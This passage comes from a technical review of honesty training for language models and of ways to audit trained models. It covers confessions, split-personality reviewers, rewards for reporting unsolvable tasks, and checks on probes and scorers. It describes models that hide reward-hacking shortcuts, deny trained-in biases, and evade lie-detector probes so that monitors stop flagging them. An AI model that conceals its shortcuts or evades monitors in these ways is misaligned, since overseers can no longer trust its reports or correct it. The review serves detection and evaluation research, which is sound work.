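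The word-count experiment fits this argument, but it is a favourable case. The judge couldn't reliably check a whole letter, but it could check one sentence once the confession identified it. The evidence was also in the text the judge was reading.

The argument also compares averages, but a policy can learn to treat cases differently. Suppose half of a model's shortcuts leave no visible trace. The grader accepts 95% of false denials about those and 5% of false denials about the rest, which still averages 50%. It accepts 90% of true confessions about either kind. Admitting every shortcut then earns 0.90 on average. Denying the untraceable ones and admitting the others earns slightly more, (0.95 + 0.90) ÷ 2 = 0.925. Similarly, Cundy and Gleave's policies told the kinds of lie their detector missed, although the detector should have made lying less rewarding than honesty.

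Getting a model to become honest is a separate problem, because a model that always denied its shortcuts would produce no confessions to reinforce. GPT-5 Thinking already made some admissions before this training. OpenAI's experiments used relatively little computing power and data, and its earlier penalty on written reasoning had looked beneficial at first too.

### Errors the model doesn't know about

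OpenAI found that almost all missed confessions came from ambiguous instructions or from errors the model hadn't recognised. Training on confessions, like training with a lie detector, can therefore make a model more honest without making its answers more accurate.

The format of a confession also limits what it can reveal. Barak and colleagues point out that a model may answer honestly about the requirements it lists and never raise a problem that nobody asked about. Written reasoning is less structured, so such a problem may appear there unprompted. They gave a monitor the confession, the reasoning or both, and measured how well it detected influences on the model's behaviour, such as a hint in the prompt. Monitors with confessions often did worse than one with the reasoning alone, but confessions sometimes helped. The tests were an imperfect match for confessions, which are about rule-breaking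 rather than influence. Confessions also worked when the model had written no reasoning, so they could be useful if future models reason in a form that people can't read.

### Reports that a grader cannot check

If the grader can't tell a true confession from a false one, it accepts both equally often, so the reward doesn't favor honesty. A developer might get around this by training the model on cases that somebody can check and hoping that its honesty carries over to other cases.

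*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that it can. The study used a version of Llama-3.3-70B that other researchers had trained to follow invented biases, such as adding the populations of countries in brackets, and to deny doing so. Because the biases were fictional, an outside reader could not recognise them as cheating. When asked directly, the model never admitted to them.

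The researchers trained an adapter to review the model's answers. The adapter switches on only after the model has written its answer, so this training can't change the answers. A stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, wrote the example reviews. It could compare answers given under neutral instructions with answers given under instructions that encouraged misbehaviour, so it had information an ordinary reviewer would lack. None of the examples contained the invented biases.

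| Reviewer | Biased answers flagged | Clean answers passed |
|---|---|---|
| The biased model, without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| An ordinary Llama-3.3-70B | 46.1% | 98.3% |
| The biased model, with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% |

The written reviews often named the bias. One said the model had included populations because its "reward model" favoured them, which was the invented story from its training. A version trained without examples about reward hacking or related subjects did almost as well, flagging 96.3% of the biased answers.

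The ordinary Llama had no training in writing reviews, so inside knowledge may not explain all of the gap between 46.1% and 96.6%. Dietz and colleagues trained each version only once and reported the best result from two to four wordings of the request. They trained the adapter on written examples, so it had no reward to exploit. The result suggests that a model can learn to report things that nobody outside could check, but not that it would keep doing so if an easily fooled grader rewarded its reports.

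### Reducing the shortcuts themselves

OpenAI presents confessions as a way to find misbehaviour, not to prevent it. To make shortcuts less common, a developer has to change the reward for the answer itself.

Hochberg considers a payment for reporting that a task can't be solved, which works like the payoffs for "I don't know" described earlier. Some reports will be false, so the developer checks a sample and pays nothing for those that turn out to be wrong. Take the penalty from the payoff table, under which a hidden shortcut earns 0.70, and add a payment of 0.80 for a report, with half of the reports checked. If an honest attempt succeeds on every solvable task and costs nothing, the best choice depends on how likely the model thinks it is that the task is unsolvable:

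| Chance that the task is unsolvable | What pays best |
|---|---|
| Below 30% | An honest attempt |
| 30–75% | A hidden shortcut |
| Above 75% | A report that the task can't be solved |

Checking fewer reports closes the gap in the middle, because reporting then earns more reward when the model is unsure. When about 18% of reports are checked, reporting replaces the hidden shortcut completely. With even fewer checks, the model starts to report tasks that it would otherwise have attempted. To find the right rate, the developer has to know how often the monitor misses hidden shortcuts, which can't be worked out from the monitor's alarms alone.

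The order of the changes matters too. Hochberg simulated a single network learning many tasks, with the penalty and the reward for reports starting together. By the end of training, reports had not replaced hidden cheating in about half the runs with a simple training algorithm and in every run with Adam, a widely used one. The network probably learned to avoid reports in general because, on solvable tasks, a report is false and earns less reward than honest work. Rewarding reports from the start of training prevented this failure in nearly all runs.

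A more direct remedy is to repair the tests so that shortcuts no longer pass. Hiding a shortcut then earns the model no more reward than disclosing it. Confessions could help developers find the tests that need repair, but Hochberg warns that developers repair only the flaws they discover. If they rely on confessions, the shortcuts that still earn reward will be the ones the model doesn't report.

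## Checking whether a trained model is more accurate

A rising reward doesn't show that a model has become more accurate, because declining, padding, copying and detector evasion can all raise it too. To find out, a developer has to compare the trained model with the base model on questions that played no part in training or in choosing a checkpoint:

1. Collect short questions with known answers, some questions that have no answer, and some prompts that call for long answers.
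2. Give both models the same questions with the same settings, and score all the answers together. If the finished system adds probes or extra samples, test the trained model without them as well. Only 10 of the 58 percentage points that Prasad and colleagues reported came from the policy itself.
3. For short answers, count how many are right, wrong and declined.
4. For long answers, count the supported, unsupported and irrelevant claims, and record the length. If the prompt supplies sources, measure how much of the wording the model copied.
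5. Score everything again with a detector that training never used, preferably one with a different model and different evidence.
6. Ask people to check a sample of the scorer's verdicts, both accepted and rejected.

The developer then has to read these measurements together, because almost any one of them can improve while the model gets no more accurate.

### Right, wrong and declined answers

Amatya and colleagues tested the five methods from their reproduction on short questions too. All the models started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and GPT-4o judged the answers. These are the results on 1,000 SimpleQA questions:

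| Training | Right | Wrong | Declined | Accuracy on attempted questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34 | 154 | 812 | 18.1% |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 21.5% |
| FactAlign | 32 | 155 | 813 | 17.1% |
| KnowRL | 32 | 146 | 822 | 18.0% |
| Reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues | 52 | 534 | 414 | 8.9% |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 4.9% |

After FLAME training, accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%, which looks like an improvement. But accuracy over all questions fell from 3.4% to 3.2%, and abstention rose from 81.2% to 85.1%. The measures are connected:

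accuracy over all questions = share attempted × accuracy on attempted questions

The share of all questions answered correctly is 0.188 × 0.181 = 0.034 for the untrained model and 0.149 × 0.215 = 0.032 for the FLAME model. The FLAME model declined 39 more questions, which left it with 37 fewer wrong answers and two fewer right ones. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from 18.1% to 21.5% because it gave fewer wrong answers, so these figures show no added knowledge.

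Users may still prefer a model that tells them fewer falsehoods. If the model had dropped 39 attempts at random, it would have lost about seven right answers instead of two, so it may have become slightly better at choosing what to decline. The numbers are too small to be sure, since the standard error of the 3.4-point difference is roughly 4 points.

Training with the reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues produced the most right answers, 52, but also more than tripled the wrong ones. Amatya and colleagues also report the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, but this model scores best on that measure too (0.066, against 0.057 for the untrained model), despite the increase in wrong answers. The share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones does reflect that increase, falling from −12 points before training to −48 after.

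A larger number of right answers doesn't prove that training added knowledge. FAITH gave 49 right answers by attempting every question, and the untrained model might have matched that if it had been forced to guess. A developer can test for new knowledge by requiring both models to answer every question.

A developer can test whether training has made a model better at declining questions by comparing the error rates of the trained and untrained models when both answer the same share of questions, as *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) does. In the FLAME example, this means dropping the untrained model's 39 least confident answers. If no more than two of those were right, the untrained model's accuracy on the rest would match or beat FLAME's.

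Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, found a clearer improvement in choosing what to answer. They trained a separate component to select which of Qwen3-14B's answers to give. With this component, the model answered 30.9% of questions on the TriviaQA benchmark and got 14.5% of those wrong, compared with 20.2% answered and 23.0% of those wrong when using a filter based on the model's own confidence. Out of 1,000 questions, that is roughly 264 right answers instead of 156, with about 45 wrong in both cases. Training the model itself with reinforcement learning gave no consistent gain.

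Questions without an answer need to be scored separately, because a model can become more accurate while getting worse at abstaining. *AbstentionBench* (2025) covers questions that leave out necessary information, rest on false assumptions or have no agreed answer. It found that training for reasoning made models more accurate but worse at abstaining.

### Two large losses on TruthfulQA

The untrained model answered 41.6% of the 817 TruthfulQA questions correctly. Training with three of the five methods changed its accuracy by no more than two percentage points. Accuracy fell to 23.1% with the reward from Xilun Chen and colleagues and to 17.0% with FAITH.

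The model trained with the reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues declined 36.8% of the questions, up from 10.8%, and its accuracy on the questions it attempted fell from 46.6% to 36.6%. If that accuracy had stayed at 46.6%, the model would have answered 0.632 × 46.6% = 29.5% of all questions correctly. So about 12 points of the drop in the share of all questions answered correctly came from declining more often, and 6 came from worse answers. FAITH declined only 2.9% of the questions, so its drop came almost entirely from wrong answers.

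The first of these models declined to answer half as often as the untrained model on SimpleQA but more than three times as often on TruthfulQA, so a single benchmark would have given a misleading picture of how cautious it had become.

Testing each stage of training separately shows that both models lost their accuracy in the supervised stage, which left them at 23.6% and 16.5%. Reinforcement learning with the reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues then turned 38 wrong answers into right ones and 42 right answers into wrong ones, about the split expected by chance. Amatya and colleagues link both losses to training that changed the format of the answers. These were the small-budget runs described earlier, so they are better evidence about how to audit a model than about the training methods.

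### How far the scorer moves the result

Among the methods that still wrote full answers, the largest change in precision from training was 7 points. Several changes to the scoring moved the results by more than that, with no change to the models:

| Change to the scoring | Effect |
|---|---|
| Remove irrelevant claims | Precision falls by 4–7 points on biographies and 11–15 on user instructions |
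| Check biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web | Precision falls by about 20 points |
| Replace GPT-4o with another judge | Up to a third of the TruthfulQA labels change |
| Leave out answers that contain no claims | FAITH's precision on user instructions rises from 10.1% to 78.1% |
| Use a newly generated version of the LongFact questions | Scores shift by about 19 points |

A person's Wikipedia article leaves out many true details, and the scorer treats a missing detail as unsupported, so the drop with Wikipedia doesn't mean that the web search had accepted that many falsehoods. Passages from these articles supported only two fifths of the claims that the web search had supported. The switch to Wikipedia also moved FLAME and the reward of Xilun Chen and colleagues from just below the untrained model to just above it.

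Large differences between models remained when the judge changed, but small ones didn't. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, the untrained model's score on TruthfulQA rose to 46.6%, and the two models with large losses remained far behind, at 29.4% and 18.6%. FLAME and FactAlign, which had been about a point apart, swapped places.

Scoring the same model twice gives an estimate of the noise. Amatya and colleagues did this on 64 prompts, and the two scores differed by 1.5 points, with a margin of error wide enough to cover the 2.7-point gain they had first measured for FactAlign's released model. They then scored that model and its base model together on 190 prompts. The gain was again 2.7 points, but the uncertainty range was now 1.3 to 4.2 points, narrow enough to rule out chance. Part of the noise comes from the first step of fact-checking, which is extracting claims from each answer. When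 the same answers were scored twice, the extracted lists of claims were identical for fewer than half of them.

Evaluators also need to check that long answers address the request. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) counts a short, evasive response as inaccurate, even if the sources fully support it.

### Checking the scorer against people and other detectors

Two researchers on Amatya's team both labelled the same 300 claims by hand without seeing VeriScore's results. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so its precision scores are probably too low. If these rates held for all the untrained model's biographies, a measured precision of 35% would correspond to an actual precision of about 57%. This estimate is rough because the sample contained equal numbers of accepted and rejected claims and mixed two kinds of prompt.

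When a checker wrongly rejects many supported claims, a model can score better by wording its true claims in a way the checker accepts, without changing its false claims. The relevance filter also wrongly removes many claims. It was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops in the table are upper limits.

Human labels have limits too. The two annotators agreed on only 78% of the claims. They also judged only whether the retrieved evidence supported a claim, so they would have accepted a falsehood if a web page repeated it.

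A second detector helps most when the policy has had no chance to adapt to it. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* describes using one language model to judge answers during training and a different one for the final test, so that the first judge's mistakes can't raise the policy's test score.

Two detectors can accept nearly the same share of claims and still disagree about individual ones. In *On-Device Deep Research at 4B* (2026), two checkers from different model families judged the same 9,226 claims. They accepted 51% and 52% of them, but gave the same verdict on only 74.9%. The paper's main finding held with both checkers, but two set-ups that were 0.1 points apart with one checker were 4 points apart with the other.

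Grading against known answers reduces the grader's influence on measured accuracy but doesn't remove it. In a small check, *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers* (2025) found that a language model used as a grader was right 92% of the time on short answers and 94% on long ones. The 8% error rate on short answers is larger than most of the differences in accuracy over all questions in the SimpleQA table, although errors that affect both models equally will partly cancel. A developer can reword the grader's instructions and see whether its verdicts change, which the *JudgeSense* (2026) benchmark measures.

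### Extra checks after training with a probe

If a probe raises fewer alarms after training, the model may have become more honest, the probe's threshold may no longer fit, or the model may be evading the probe. Four checks help distinguish these explanations.

*Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) describes a way to separate changes in behaviour from changes in the probe's readings. The researchers ran 553 responses that they had already labelled for reward hacking through the model before and after training. Because the text was the same, any change in the probe's alarms had to come from the model's activations.

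A frozen linear probe still flagged nearly all the hacking responses, with few false alarms, when the monitor's score had been part of a reward. When the score had been used directly as a loss, each run's own monitor flagged nothing after 720 steps, in all three runs of each of the four monitor types. A developer who saw only that there were no alarms could have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving well.

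A frozen probe can also fail after an ordinary model update. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) reports that refitting probes after an update changed their AUROC by a median of no more than 0.01, but the frozen threshold no longer gave the intended false positive rate. The developer should therefore reset the threshold on fresh labelled answers and refit the probe before suspecting evasion.

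If the frozen probe still scores lies higher than truths, only its threshold needs changing. If only a refit probe does, the model's representation has moved but can still be read. If neither does, the model may no longer represent the difference, or may represent it in a form that this type of probe can't read. Jayabahu recommends reporting the frozen and refit results side by side, since either can mislead on its own.

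The examples used for refitting should cover several kinds of lie. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes trained on one of five types of truth worked on the other four, but did poorly on sycophantic lies and on lies told where the usual expectation of honesty was reversed. A probe trained on all the types together did well on all of them.

**Accuracy should be tested on questions with known answers.** A probe that still separates true from false doesn't show that the model tells the truth. In the collapsed runs of Bottman and Oblomkov, the frozen probe still ranked the puzzles well while the models called nearly every underivable puzzle derivable. In the runs that ended honest, the same probe, with its original threshold, was right on 91–99.6% of puzzles. Only comparing the models' answers with the known answers showed which runs had collapsed.

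The developer should also split the results by the correct answer. Two of Jayabahu's policies each gave rivals the same answer whatever the secret bit was, and were right only when the bit happened to match. They lied to rivals in 46.5% and 53.5% of conversations, so without the split they seemed to be honest about half the time.

A model may also make little use of information that a probe can read. On a policy that lied to every rival, Jayabahu's probe read the true bit perfectly. But at the layers and strengths tested, pushing the activations along the probe's direction made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful.

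**Reading the answers** helps because good scores can hide bad results. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) gives two examples. In one, training through the probe made the activations so large that the training code began to exclude the affected tokens from the loss, which was partly why the loss was low. In the other, the reward came from a frozen base model, as in Prasad and colleagues' method, and the Llama model's activations stayed close to normal. With long enough training, its answers still turned into moralising passages or repeated refusals, which scored well for harmlessness.

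### Matching results to explanations

The table gives the most likely explanation for each pattern of results. One model can fit several rows, for instance if it pads its long answers and declines to answer short questions more often.

| Change from the base model | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More right answers and fewer wrong ones, at similar abstention and length. An unused detector and a human check agree. | Real gain |
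| Accuracy on attempts or precision rises. Abstention rises or answers get shorter, and the number of right answers or supported claims doesn't grow. | Selective answering |
| Right answers increase, but wrong answers increase much more and abstention falls. | More guessing |
| Supported claims increase, but relevant supported claims don't. Readers don't prefer the answers. | Padding |
| Support from the supplied sources rises along with the share of copied words. Right answers stay level or fall. | Copying |
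| The training detector flags less, but wrong answers to known questions are as common as before. The frozen probe misses old lies on replay, or an unused detector still finds new ones. | Detector evasion, once a reset threshold has ruled out simple drift |
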